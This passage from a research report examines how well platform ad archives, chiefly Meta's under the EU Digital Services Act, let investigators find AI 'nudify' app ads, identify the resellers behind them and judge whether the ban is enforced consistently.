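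It is less clear whether Meta's archive still holds old European political ads. Meta's seven-year rule for political ads should cover them. But NetLab UFRJ, which ran its tests after the ban, reports that the EU archive covers ads of every type from the past year and that the website can no longer export any of them. It doesn't report whether older political ads were still there.

### The right to ask for data

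Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, can request data from very large platforms in two ways. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The first way is to apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, but they do not have to belong to a university. The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, which monitors these requests, reports that applicants faced inconsistent forms, delays and poor data in the first year.

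Whether researchers get access to data depends heavily on the platform. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a lecture in which Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS noted that platforms disagree even about what counts as public. Elsewhere on his blog, Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of researchers' applications for data access, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The figures rely partly on researchers' own reports, and people who were refused may be more likely to report it, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain.

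The second way, vetted access, can cover data that platforms keep private. It is the more interesting option for research on nudify ads because it might extend to rejected ads and the instructions that reviewers followed. A national regulator decides whether the researcher qualifies, then asks the platform for the data on her behalf. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision for most large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

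Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven things that applicants have to show:

- affiliation with a research organization;
- independence from commercial interests;
- disclosure of the project's funding;
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential;
- a need for this particular data over this particular period;
- a purpose connected with systemic risks in the EU or with platforms' measures against them;
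- a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

The first condition alone would probably rule out a publication such as Indicator, which has found many of the known nudify ads. Applicants must also first consider whether public data would be enough.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi belonged to a team of two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study how paid political content had spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which is close to what a study of ad review would need.

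Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application was refused on 19 February 2026, having failed on five of the seven points. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, accepts documents only in English and Irish, and theirs were in another language. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law.

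Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They prepared the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better. But two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, and a small team without that experience would have found it even harder.

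By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about advertising transparency, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, cited a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained any data by then. When Weller lectured in mid-September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, regulators had still not approved a single application, by Bruns's account. Until they approve one that concerns ad review, researchers won't know whether a platform has to hand over the ads it rejected.

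## Do the archives show who paid for an ad and who saw it?

In the EU, if a search does turn up a nudify ad, its entry should also show who paid for it, on whose behalf it ran, how many people saw it and which groups the advertiser chose to target. The platform can count viewers itself, but it mostly relies on the advertiser to enter the names.

### Names that anyone can type

All four archives that ÖIAT compared have payer and advertiser fields, and in all four the advertiser can enter any text. Meta made the fields compulsory in August 2023 for ads that target the EU. In its technical documentation, Meta describes each as a line of text of up to 512 characters. An advertiser who leaves a field empty gets an error message, but the documentation lists no error for a false name.

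Honest advertisers can fill in the fields with little effort. Fine (2023) told developers in *New Marketing and MPA API Requirements for Facebook and Instagram Ads Targeting* that they could save the beneficiary's and payer's names for a whole ad account, and Meta would add them to each new group of ads. Meta also suggests names based on the account's recent activity but does not guarantee that they are correct (*Ad Account Dsa Recommendations*, 2023). According to Jon Loomer's guide for advertisers, *Beneficiary and Payer Requirements for Meta Ads in the European Union*, the form lists the business's verified name in a menu and has a free text box for any other name.

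On 10 September 2025 Indicator published an investigation with the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies online harms to democracy. It covered 4,215 ads that Meta had run for 15 nudify services since announcing new measures against such ads three months earlier. Indicator found that companies behind the ads had entered names such as "ddd" and "111" in the EU disclosure fields. AI Forensics' *A Pill Hard To Swallow*, a study of more than 46,000 ads for health scams on Meta, found that advertisers "commonly abused" the same fields.

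A name like "ddd" is obviously false, but the name of a real, uninvolved company is much harder to detect because it will look valid even when checked against a company register. A count of nonsense names therefore gives only a minimum for the number of false names.

### Verified names in Singapore and Taiwan

Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found that disclosures for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate. The reason may be that advertisers targeting these places can't simply type "ddd" as the payer or advertiser. According to Meta's documentation, those fields take the ID number of an identity that Meta has already verified.

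Singapore's verification rule covers every advertiser, including those whose worldwide campaigns include the country. Hyde-Carter (2025), in *All Advertisers Delivering Ads to Audiences in Singapore Required to Complete Verification*, warned that Meta might reject or pause ads from advertisers who did not comply. The government had first let Facebook verify only selected advertisers, but reports of scam ads there rose by 12% during the trial, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end June*. Advertisers now have to upload government-issued ID.

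Taiwan's law against fraud requires platforms to show who pays for ads. Its digital ministry fined Meta NT$1 million and later that year NT$15 million (about US$513,000) for failing to disclose advertiser information, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. The Taiwanese records are therefore better than the European ones but have also had gaps.

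Verification may not explain the whole difference. An advertiser who wants to stay anonymous can leave Singapore out of its campaign, so the ads that run there probably come from advertisers with less to hide. A fairer comparison would use only ads that ran in both Singapore and the EU. Such ads could also help investigators, because an entry with a nonsense name in its EU fields might have a verified name for Singapore.

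Collecting the verified names in bulk is difficult. Meta's *Archived Ad*, the list of data available through the API, includes payers and advertisers only for ads that reached the EU, and labels them "reported". Some other countries have narrower verification rules than Singapore. Meta (2025) told developers that in Thailand only some advertisers have to verify, and the rest may do so voluntarily.

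### When the name belongs to a reseller

The EU fields can still help researchers trace related advertisers, as in the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*. Its researchers were looking at sexually explicit ads for AI apps when they noticed that many entries listed GatherOne, a Chinese advertising agency, as both advertiser and payer. Others listed a Hong Kong company with a different name but gave GatherOne's website. Corporate records showed that a Beijing company used the GatherOne brand, had an office at the Hong Kong company's address, and was controlled by the same person. By searching for more pages with either name, the researchers found a network that had run thousands of nudify ads.

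Anybody can type anything into these fields, so GatherOne's name alone would not prove that it had placed the ads. Its reply makes it much more likely that the company did, because GatherOne confirmed the corporate structure and said that it had stopped accepting new ad accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* links at least 40 more ads to the same company, but on the thinner evidence of "name similarity".

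However, GatherOne does not appear to have made the apps. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, and Meta sells nearly all of its ads there through eleven authorized resellers. These resellers can share their accounts with smaller agencies, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Tech Transparency Project. A developer, a small agency and a large reseller may therefore all be behind one ad, but the archive has fields for only two names, and the developer is not shown when the reseller's name fills both.

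Article 39 requires archives to name the person or company on whose behalf the ad ran, which in this case should be the app's developer. A sample record in the *Meta Ad Library Ad Details API Documentation* from SearchApi, a company that sells access to archive data, lists the agency Mediaplus as the payer and the carmaker BMW as the advertiser. The fields should look like this when an agency is involved.

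The saved names that Fine described may explain some of the GatherOne entries. If a reseller sets up an ad account with its own name as both advertiser and payer, Meta will add that name to each client's ads until somebody changes it. The record would look the same whether the reseller was careless or deliberately concealing the client. In the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a few of the ads listed one of three other Chinese resellers in both fields.

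An investigator looking for the client can check the ad's landing page, since app stores usually list an app's developer. The Tech Transparency Project found developers with addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong this way, although one address was a parcel shop in Denmark and some apps were no longer in the stores. The Facebook pages behind the ads were less helpful, and one described itself as a tempura restaurant.

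A reseller's name is still important to a regulator because Meta has a business relationship with the reseller and can refuse its ads, even if it has never dealt with the developer.

### How many people saw the ad

The four archives that ÖIAT compared give very different amounts of detail about an ad's audience in the EU:

| Archive | Reach | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A figure for each ad, divided by age, gender and location | Age, gender and location |
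| Snapchat | A figure for each ad | Age and gender |
| TikTok | A wide range, such as 0–1,000 or 1,000–10,000 | Age, gender and country, and occasionally interests and other criteria |
| Google | A wide range, for one chosen country at a time | Broad types of criteria only |

Meta's reach figures for commercial ads cover the EU and the UK. They count accounts, so a person with several unlinked accounts may be counted more than once. Adding up the reach of different ads causes a bigger problem, because someone who sees five ads for one app is counted five times, and Meta's API gives no combined figure that removes the repeats.

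Indicator put the reach of the 4,215 nudify ads it studied at 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, or about 85 per ad. If that total is a sum of the ads' separate figures, it probably counts some people more than once. If the same ads had run on TikTok with the same reach, more than nine in ten of them would have fallen into the lowest range TikTok reports, 0 to 1,000 users. If all of them had, an outsider could have said only that their total reach was between zero and 4.2 million.

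Most of the world has no reach figures for commercial ads. Indicator estimated, "based purely on relative population numbers", that the global reach of the ads was comfortably above a million. The assumptions behind such an estimate are easier to see in a formula:

T = R × (1 + k × P₂ / P₁)

Here T is the worldwide total and R is the known reach in the EU and the UK. P₁ is the population of the EU and the UK, about 520 million, and P₂ is the population of the other countries where the ads could run. The factor k is the ratio of the chance that a person in those other countries saw the ads to the chance that a person in the EU or the UK did. Scaling by population alone assumes that k is 1.

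Excluding China, P₂ is about 6.3 billion. If k is 1, T is 359,547 × 13.1, or about 4.7 million. T stays above a million as long as k is at least 0.15, so Indicator's estimate holds even if people elsewhere were far less likely to see the ads.

It is less secure if the ads ran in only a few countries. The Next Web (2026) reports that earlier nudify ads on Meta were for tools marketed mainly to people in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and Germany. If the only viewers outside Europe were in the US, Canada and Australia, P₂ falls to about 410 million, and with k at 1 the total is only about 640,000. But if the European viewers were also concentrated in the UK and Germany, P₁ falls to about 150 million and the total rises to 1.3 million. Meta's breakdown by country could show whether the European viewers were concentrated there, but k depends on figures that Meta doesn't publish.

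The Tech Transparency Project studied 332 ads with child sexual abuse imagery. Meta's archive gave their combined reach as more than 29,000 people in the EU and 6,800 in the UK. It also showed that 262 of the ads had run in the United States, 120 in Australia and 84 in India, but not how many people saw them there.

An estimate scaled up from European figures also leaves out campaigns that ran only in countries such as India or the United States, because Meta removes those ads from its archive when they stop running.

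### Which audience the advertiser chose

Meta's archive shows the ages, genders and locations that an advertiser selected. It doesn't show whether the advertiser also chose people by their interests, uploaded a list of existing customers, or asked for people who resemble those customers (a "lookalike audience"). Open Rights Group (2025), a British campaign organization, has called on Meta to publish this information.

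Benzaamia and colleagues compared the archives' targeting information with the notices that platforms show to users who ask why they are seeing an ad. For the 580 Facebook and Instagram ads they had matched to Meta's archive, the age and gender information always agreed. Location agreed too, except that the archive was sometimes more precise than the notice. But the notices for 422 of these ads also included the user's interests or behavior, which the archive never showed.

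This omission may hide Meta's choices more than the advertisers'. In the team's wider Instagram sample, 97% of the explanations based on interests or behavior attributed these traits to the platform's own inferences. Article 39 of the DSA lists only the groups the advertiser intended to reach, but a recital (introductory text explaining the law's purpose) says that archives should also include the delivery criteria.

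Google's archive lists five broad types of targeting criteria, such as "Demographic info" and "Topics of interest", but not the values chosen. A user can learn that an advertiser used demographic information, but not whether it targeted men or people over 50. Of the 189 YouTube ads that the team could match, 79 had notices mentioning interests, and the archive omitted interests for 42% of those 79. It has no field for lookalike audiences or time of day, so it always omitted these.

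X's archive contains more detail but does not label it, so an entry might include "computer games" without showing whether the advertiser chose people interested in games or posts containing those words. The archive omitted interests for 68% of the ads whose notices mentioned them, customer lists for 93% and lookalike audiences for 99%. For one ad, the notice listed an interest in data centers, while the archive listed laptop and desktop computers.

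The notices are not fully reliable either. In another test, the team ran 60 searches on YouTube from four new profiles with different privacy settings and found 11 ads that appeared on all four. The profile with both personalization and search history switched on got notices that listed search terms as a reason. Notices on the other three listed only the time of day and general location, although those profiles had seen the same ads after the same searches. So when a notice and an archive entry disagree, the error could be in the notice.

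To avoid relying on notices, the team bought a YouTube campaign aimed at France. They chose a location, which Google requires, and left age, gender, interests, keywords, devices and languages unrestricted. They turned on the automated settings that let Google find a suitable audience. Google's archive listed three criteria for the campaign: location, demographic information and "contextual signals", which cover things like search terms and the videos people watch. It attributed all three to the advertiser, although the team had chosen only the location.

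Google's software may have added the other two criteria while optimizing the campaign, in which case the archive attributed the platform's decisions to the advertiser. Or Google may not have used them at all, and the entry was wrong. One campaign isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A second campaign with the automated settings off would help, because if the same two criteria appeared again, optimization would be an unlikely explanation.

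### Do advertisers steer nudify ads to particular groups?

These errors make the targeting information for a nudify ad on Google almost useless. An entry that lists demographic information does not show that the advertiser targeted men or young people, because a campaign open to everyone could produce the same entry.

Meta's archive is much better for this purpose. It shows whether an advertiser limited an ad to men and whether the minimum age was 18 or 13. The Tech Transparency Project could therefore report, for instance, that one of the ads in its study of child abuse imagery targeted adult men.

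The researcher can also compare the chosen audience with the people who saw the ad. In SearchApi's sample record of the BMW ad, the advertiser selected all genders between 18 and 65, but the Italians aged 45 to 54 who saw it were 99 men, three women and one person of unknown gender. A similar record for a nudify ad would show that it went almost entirely to men, but the cause could be a list of past customers, an interest the archive doesn't display, or software that had learned men were more likely to click.

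TikTok shows the gender and age range an advertiser selected, but not who saw the ad. In December 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok that included publishing demographic totals for reach. ÖIAT found that TikTok had implemented none of its commitments by April 2026.

With ordinary products, researchers can study the platform's part in choosing who sees an ad by buying ads, leaving every audience setting open and checking who receives them. They can't responsibly do this with a real ad for a nudify app, because it would promote the app. A harmless ad for a photo editor could show whether Meta's software favors men when delivering ads for that kind of product, but nudify ads may attract different clicks, and the software may deliver them differently.

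## What have the archives revealed about ads for AI abuse services?

Despite these faults, a few journalists and watchdog groups have used the archives to find tens of thousands of nudify ads and trace some of them to the companies that placed them. Nearly all of this work relied on Meta's Ad Library.

### From one ad to a network

Investigations often start when someone happens to see an ad. Greece Fact Check's *From Facebook to Google Play* (2026) describes one that began with Facebook ads in Greece. The Quint, an Indian news site, investigated five apps after its team saw ads for three of them in a single January.

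An investigator who finds one ad can look up its Page in the Ad Library and see the Page's other ads, which can be numerous. One Page that the Tech Transparency Project examined ran hundreds of ads over four months in 2026.

The investigator then checks where the ads lead, because several Pages may be sending people to the same website or app. Grouping ads by web address can make one service look like several, though. In 2024 the newsletter that later became Indicator found a service running ads from eight Pages that led to different addresses, but the websites all did the same thing.

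For ads that ran in the EU, the payer and advertiser fields may connect Pages that otherwise seem unrelated, as they did with GatherOne. Profile details may also suggest a link. One GatherOne-linked Page had no followers and a woman's name, and the Tech Transparency Project found hundreds of other Pages with that name that had the same profile picture or listed the same nonexistent New Hampshire town as home.

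An invented town shared by several Pages is good evidence that one person or program made them. Similar ads are much weaker evidence. Greece Fact Check found almost identical graphics and slogans in ads for apps from different developers, which could mean a common owner, a common agency or copying. A matching logo also proves little, since Indicator found one nudify site that seemed to be impersonating a larger competitor.

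App store listings are little help in finding out what an advertised product does. Greece Fact Check traced 33 sexually explicit ads to 20 products, 17 of them apps in Google's or Apple's store. The stores presented the apps as general tools for editing photos and making videos, with none of the sexual material from the ads. Greece Fact Check did not test the apps, so it cannot report whether they could do what the ads promised.

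The Tech Transparency Project tested some of the apps. It used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, to pose as a customer in the Netherlands for one Android app, because the ads had run in the EU and the app might have been different elsewhere. Some apps blocked screenshots, so the researchers photographed the screen with a second device. They used only free features, so they couldn't check what paying subscribers got. Other apps were removed from the stores before the researchers could try them.

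Apps that could not be tested therefore can't be counted as having passed. According to Indicator, researchers who manually tested 155 face-swap apps found that 109 could make sexual images of people without their consent, and another 16 blocked only some of the attempts.

Test results also go out of date because apps change. Apple told the Tech Transparency Project that some developers had submitted apps that followed its rules and only later revealed the apps' ability to undress people. The group classed another app as a nudify app in April 2026, but by July its developer had apparently removed the templates in question.

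Indicator generally bases its counts on what the ads promise, while the Tech Transparency Project's strictest figure includes only apps that it verified. Indicator's approach will include some scams, since it found ads for services that seemed unable to produce the images they promised. These still count as AI abuse services because of what they advertise, but they harm the customer, who pays and gets nothing.

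### The first large counts

Early counts were small. In the summer of 2024, Indicator's predecessor found 15 nudify ads on Google Search and, a few weeks later, at least 222 ads for five nudify tools on Meta.

In January 2025 it reported a much larger figure, 8,010 ads for one service on Facebook and Instagram. The ads ran in the first two weeks of that month, according to Quartz. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reported that nearly all of the service's visitors came from Meta's platforms. An ad archive can't show this because it doesn't record clicks. The traffic figure suggests that the service would have had few customers without the ads. Senator Dick Durbin made the same point in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, calling the app "otherwise little used".

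EMARKETER's *Explicit deepfake ads on Meta platforms present major concerns for brand safety* reports that CBS News searched the Ad Library a few months later and found at least hundreds of nudify ads across Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Messenger and Meta's Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Meta said it had removed the ads, deleted the Pages behind them and permanently blocked the web addresses.

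### Meta's lawsuit and new measures

In June 2025, within days of the CBS report, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind the service in the January count. Duffy reported for CNN in *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules* that, according to Meta's complaint, the company had run more than 87,000 ads that broke the rules by February 2025, a figure no outsider could have produced. The company had allegedly bought the ads through at least 170 business accounts and shown them on more than 135 Pages.

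By June, Indicator had identified more than ten thousand ads for all nudify services combined. Even if Joy Timeline had run every one of them, that would be only about an eighth of the 87,000 ads Meta attributes to the company. Meta's figure is a plaintiff's claim and may cover a longer period. But many of the ads targeted the United States, Canada and Australia, where commercial ads leave the archive when they stop running, which probably explains much of the gap.

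Meta announced several other measures on the same day:

- software designed to recognize nudify ads even when they contain no nudity;
- matching tools to find copies of ads it had already removed;
- a longer list of words, phrases and emojis for its systems to look for;
- investigations of whole networks of accounts, four of which it said it had disrupted since January;
- sharing the addresses of nudify sites and apps with other companies through Lantern, a program of the industry group Tech Coalition.

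Meta had passed on more than 3,800 addresses through Lantern since the end of March. It also said that dealing with Joy Timeline had cost it $289,000. Outsiders can't compare this sum with what Meta earned from the 87,000 ads because Meta's ad archive gives no prices for commercial ads.

The day before the announcement, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for Joy Timeline's network and more than 100 for other nudify services. Meta removed the ads when Indicator reported them.

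### What investigators found afterwards

The audit that Indicator and the American Sunlight Project published in September 2025 was the first test of the new measures. It covered 15 services, mostly websites, including three apps in Apple's or Google's store. Meta had already deleted many of the 4,215 ads in the audit, but 163 were still running a few days before publication. After the two groups contacted Meta, it removed hundreds of ads and at least twenty Pages and accounts. When Indicator checked those removals, it found that the operator of one blocked website had already run 330 more ads through other Pages.

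Three weeks later, Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* reported over 1,000 more nudify ads, most of them placed since June. It separately counted more than 2,000 sexually explicit or suggestive ads for "AI girlfriend" apps, which offer a simulated partner.

In January 2026, Indicator put the number of nudify ads in 2025 at more than 25,000. It had found at least 4,431 since 4 December, for 13 websites and six apps. Most of these services were small, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. The most popular services relied more on referrals from adult websites, so ad counts are a poor guide to which services people use most.

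Indicator's next large audit covered ads since February 2026 and found at least 11,336. Of these, 5,909 (52%) promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta, which reflects badly on the company. However, known names are the easiest for an investigator to look up, so returning advertisers may be overrepresented in the sample.

In its July 2026 report, the Tech Transparency Project traced ads through the company that paid for them, GatherOne. The 210 Pages in the report had run 30,800 ads, and the 43 Pages with verified nudify apps had run more than 7,600 ads for those apps. In total, 160 of the 210 Pages, including many without verified nudify apps, had run ads that were sexual, showed AI-made kissing or promoted "adult" apps. GatherOne says it generates more than 30,000 ads a month for all its clients, so the 30,800 would be about one month of its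 output.

Greece Fact Check examined a much smaller set of ads and found that the payers included GatherOne's Hong Kong company and another reseller, Meetsocial, which a consulting firm ranked in 2023 as Meta's largest Chinese reseller. This somewhat supports the GatherOne finding, because Greece Fact Check started from ads on Facebook rather than from a reseller's name.

In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported 332 ads that contained child sexual abuse imagery, some of it using photos of real children. The group verified that 182 of the ads led to apps in Apple's store that could undress people or put them into sexual videos. Others promoted different products, including software for disguising a user's location. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* reports that the first batch of ads came from the Ad Library and ran between November 2025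 and August 2026. The researchers reported everything they found to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material.

### Why the counts don't add up to a trend

| When the ads ran | Who counted | What they counted | Ads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks of January 2025 | Indicator (then a newsletter) | One service | 8,010 |
| Reported in June 2025 | CBS News | Nudify ads on five Meta services | Hundreds |
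| 11 June to early September 2025 | Indicator and the American Sunlight Project | 15 services | 4,215 |
| All of 2025 | Indicator | Nudify ads | More than 25,000 |
| 4 December 2025 to January 2026 | Indicator | 13 websites and 6 apps | 4,431 |
| From February 2026 | Indicator | Websites that promise to undress people | 11,336 |
| Found between April and June 2026 | Tech Transparency Project | Verified apps advertised by 43 Pages linked to GatherOne | More than 7,600 |
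| Mostly 2026 | Tech Transparency Project | Ads with child sexual abuse imagery, for any product | 332 |

Every figure in the table is a minimum because the archive and its search results have gaps. The Tech Transparency Project's count of 7,600 also excludes any app the group could not test.

The figures can't be added together, because the same ad can appear in more than one row. Ads from December 2025 are in both Indicator's annual total and its count of 4,431. Indicator and the Tech Transparency Project both covered the spring of 2026, and at least 40 of Indicator's ads seemed to be GatherOne's. If the annual total includes the 8,010 ads from January, one service's ads from two weeks make up almost a third of it.

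Converting the counts to daily rates doesn't make them much easier to compare. The January 2025 count works out at about 570 ads a day, the summer 2025 count at 46 and the count for that winter at 92. The first figure describes one very active advertiser, and the other two describe different lists of services. Search effort also varied, and nobody has published a measure of it. The rates therefore don't establish that Meta's June measures cut nudify ads by more than nine tenths, or that the number then doubled.

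The totals also depend on what investigators choose to include. Indicator described a fashion start-up's app that lets people change the clothes in a photo. The app's website had a prominent button for undressing the person in the photo, and some of its ads urged users to try the app on pictures of neighbors and friends' wives. One researcher might class this as a nudify app and count the company's dozens of ads, while another might class it as a fashion app with an ugly feature and leave them out.

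The number of ads also doesn't measure how many people saw them. If an advertiser divides a budget among a hundred ads, the campaign will look a hundred times larger in a count than if the same budget had gone to a single ad.

Other researchers can't easily check the figures. The ads in the January 2025 count have already expired from Meta's archive, though Indicator gives its paying members a spreadsheet of the actors in its latest audit. Indicator says in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, that it contacts platforms before publishing and that no company has ever disputed its findings. Platforms have usually removed the ads instead, which is fair evidence that the ads broke the rules, but a company has little reason to correct a count that is too low.

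### Who acted on the findings

Each publication led to removals, mostly of the items it had named. Google deleted three apps from its store after Indicator's January 2026 audit. Apple and Google together removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged by June. After the September report on child abuse imagery, Apple took down the three nudify apps in one group that were still available, and Google said it had suspended all the apps the researchers had reported to it.

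Meta said it had also removed the first batch of those ads from its archive, according to AdNews' *Ads for child sexual exploitation reportedly ran across Instagram and Facebook*. There is a strong case for doing so when ads contain illegal images of children. Researchers had found dozens of these ads in the Ad Library after they stopped running, where any visitor could see their content and there was no button to report them.

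GatherOne's freeze covered only new ad accounts for nudify and similar services, though the company also promised a "comprehensive compliance upgrade". Claims Journal reports that GatherOne told Bloomberg it had permanently ended advertising access for the company behind one app, which had disappeared from Google's store on 21 July. Meta banned the same app and blocked links to several others.

Until then, Meta had been on good terms with GatherOne, which received four performance awards at a Meta event in Hong Kong in January 2026. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, argues that Meta could stop these ads before they run but would lose revenue by doing so. Meta replies that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk cancelled ads, fines and closed accounts. The archive can't settle whether revenue is the motive, because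 it has no record of Meta's dealings with its resellers.

It is also unclear how much the ads helped the apps. A handful of the apps in the GatherOne report had more than 2.5 million downloads combined, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those downloads came from the ads.

### Why nearly all the evidence concerns Meta

Nudify ads are easiest to find in Meta's archive, because keyword searches are impossible or unreliable in its main rivals' archives. Meta may well carry more of these ads than other platforms, but the table above would look much the same if they were common everywhere.

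Investigators have found them elsewhere by other means. On TikTok, the AI detection company Copyleaks found more than 50 sexually suggestive ads for apps and websites that promoted nonconsensual deepfakes, between December 2025 and February 2026. Business Insider, which published the findings, saw more than a dozen itself in March. Copyleaks based its estimate of the audience, tens of thousands of views, on the view counts that TikTok displays in public, and the article does not mention TikTok's archive. (Copyleaks has also studied TikTok ads that use fabricated celebrities to promote scams, according to Bîzgă (2026), in *Deepfake scams using Taylor Swift and Rihanna flood TikTok, report warns*, but those are ads that deceive the viewer.)

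In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found that Apple and Google were running ads for nudify apps in their app stores' search results. 404 Media has reported that such ads also appeared on X. None of the investigations described here covered Snapchat.

The Tech Transparency Project's July report covered only Facebook and Instagram, but GatherOne's website says the company also places ads on Google, TikTok and X. Researchers could therefore use GatherOne to compare platforms. They can search Google's archive by advertiser name, so they could look up GatherOne and its Hong Kong company there. This search would miss ads that GatherOne placed under its clients' names, but it would take only an afternoon.

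The focus on Meta is also partly due to the small number of investigators. Indicator, which describes itself as a two-person publication, and the Tech Transparency Project produced almost every count in the table. Both have tended to follow up their earlier findings, which is sensible for a small team and also leads them back to the same platform.

It probably also explains some of the attention to nudify apps. None of the audits in the table counted ads for voice-cloning tools sold for impersonation, chatbots sold for fraud, or services that make fake identity documents. These investigators were looking for something else, so such ads may still run on Meta.

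Some of these services would be harder to identify in an archive, even if somebody looked. A nudify ad usually makes its purpose clear because that is its selling point. A voice-cloning tool has lawful uses, such as narrating audiobooks, and its ad may mention only those. Testing the tool wouldn't show whether it is sold for abuse, because narrators and fraudsters would use the same function. An investigator would need evidence of how the company markets it and to whom.

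Companion apps are the closest to a second case. Indicator's *AI companions* lists an April 2026 report on apps with millions of downloads that advertise themselves as tools for impersonation. The Tech Transparency Project tested one that let users upload anyone's photo and turn that person into a simulated girlfriend that sent suggestive pictures. Many other companion apps offer only invented characters. Indicator's 2,000 ads for AI girlfriends could include both kinds, and someone would have to check the ads one by one to separate them.

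## Can an archive show whether a platform enforces its rules consistently?

Thousands of nudify ads have run on Meta's platforms despite an outright ban. Any review of this size will miss some ads, as Meta acknowledges, so the misses alone don't show that Meta enforces the ban inconsistently. Consistent enforcement would mean that a platform:

- treats like ads alike, whoever places them;
- stops advertisers who keep breaking the rule;
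- cites the rule that the ad actually broke;
- acts while the ad is still running.

### Identical ads, different answers

During its study of 332 ads with child sexual abuse imagery, the Tech Transparency Project reported 129 ads to Meta while they were still running, marking each as apparent sexual exploitation of someone under 18. Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It replied that 73 of the ads did not break its advertising standards and that it had already removed the other 56, although six of those were still visible in the Ad Library. By the group's count, Meta never said it had removed an ad because of a report.

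On 2 September 2026, Meta removed every ad in the study that was still up, hours after the group sent it the findings. If the 73 ads were among them, Meta reversed all of those decisions.

Meta also treated identical ads differently: it had removed one ad, but when the group reported an exact copy, Meta replied that the copy complied with its standards. Ads that look the same can sometimes deserve different treatment because they may link to different products, but no link could make this material acceptable. Meta says that since 2019 it has had software that recognizes identical and nearly identical images, so the fault probably lies in how it applies that software to ads.

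AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) found that Meta had approved more than 3,000 pornographic ads within a year, but removed identical content when ordinary accounts posted it. Meta's systems could evidently recognize the material, but its ad review did not block it.

An archive helps with such comparisons only while both ads are visible. Once the platform removes one, later viewers will find the other ad and an entry without content.

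### Advertisers who came back

Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 nudify ads in Indicator's latest audit and took no action against the other 1,616. The total included the 5,909 ads for websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported.

Meta must have removed at least 4,293 (73%) of the 5,909 repeat ads, since it left only 1,616 ads untouched in total. It therefore judged most of the repeat ads to be violations after they had started running, yet it kept accepting new ads for the same websites and publishers.

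Ads that reuse reported addresses are stronger evidence of inconsistency than the overall number of ads, because software can easily compare an ad's link with a list of reported addresses. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. That may be true of many advertisers, but one who reuses a reported address has adapted very little. Some of the 5,909 ads may have shared only a publisher with earlier ads, which would have made them harder to recognize.

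The Tech Transparency Project found a similar pattern among the 210 Pages linked to the reseller GatherOne. Meta had removed ads from 179 of them, and at least two dozen continued to advertise afterwards. One Page ran an ad from 19 January to 1 February 2026 that Meta removed under its child sexual exploitation policy. The Page ran another 340 ads after 1 February.

The archive gives the dates when the offending ad ran but not the date when Meta removed it, so those 340 ads have two possible explanations. If Meta removed the ad on 1 February, it knowingly let the Page keep advertising after a very serious violation. If it removed the ad months later, many of the 340 may have run before Meta noticed anything, and the failure was slow detection.

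The group also cites Reuters reporting that Meta exempts its Chinese resellers' accounts from immediate action when its software flags their ads. If so, Meta deliberately treats some advertisers differently, which would explain much of what the archive shows. Outsiders could not have learned this from the archive, which doesn't record which advertisers get special treatment.

### The rule in the notice

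When Meta removes an ad in the EU, it leaves a notice in the archive that usually names the policy the ad broke. By 1 September, Meta had removed 183 of the 332 ads in the child abuse imagery study. The notices on 113 of them (62%) did not mention children. They cited policies on adult nudity or adult sexual exploitation, or stated only that Meta had later disabled the account or Page. Meta corrected all 113 after the Tech Transparency Project pointed them out.

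A wrong label distorts counts even after the ad is gone. Anyone counting child exploitation ads by their notices would have missed most of these, and the group suspects that Meta's published statistics on the subject have the same problem.

The notices on nudify ads are also hard to interpret. If a notice cites the nudity policy instead of the exploitation policy, Meta may have removed the ad for its pictures without recognizing the service it promoted. That would help explain why the next ad for the same service, with tamer pictures, gets through. So outsiders can't use the notices to count how many ads Meta recognized as promoting nudify services.

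### What the law takes out of the entry

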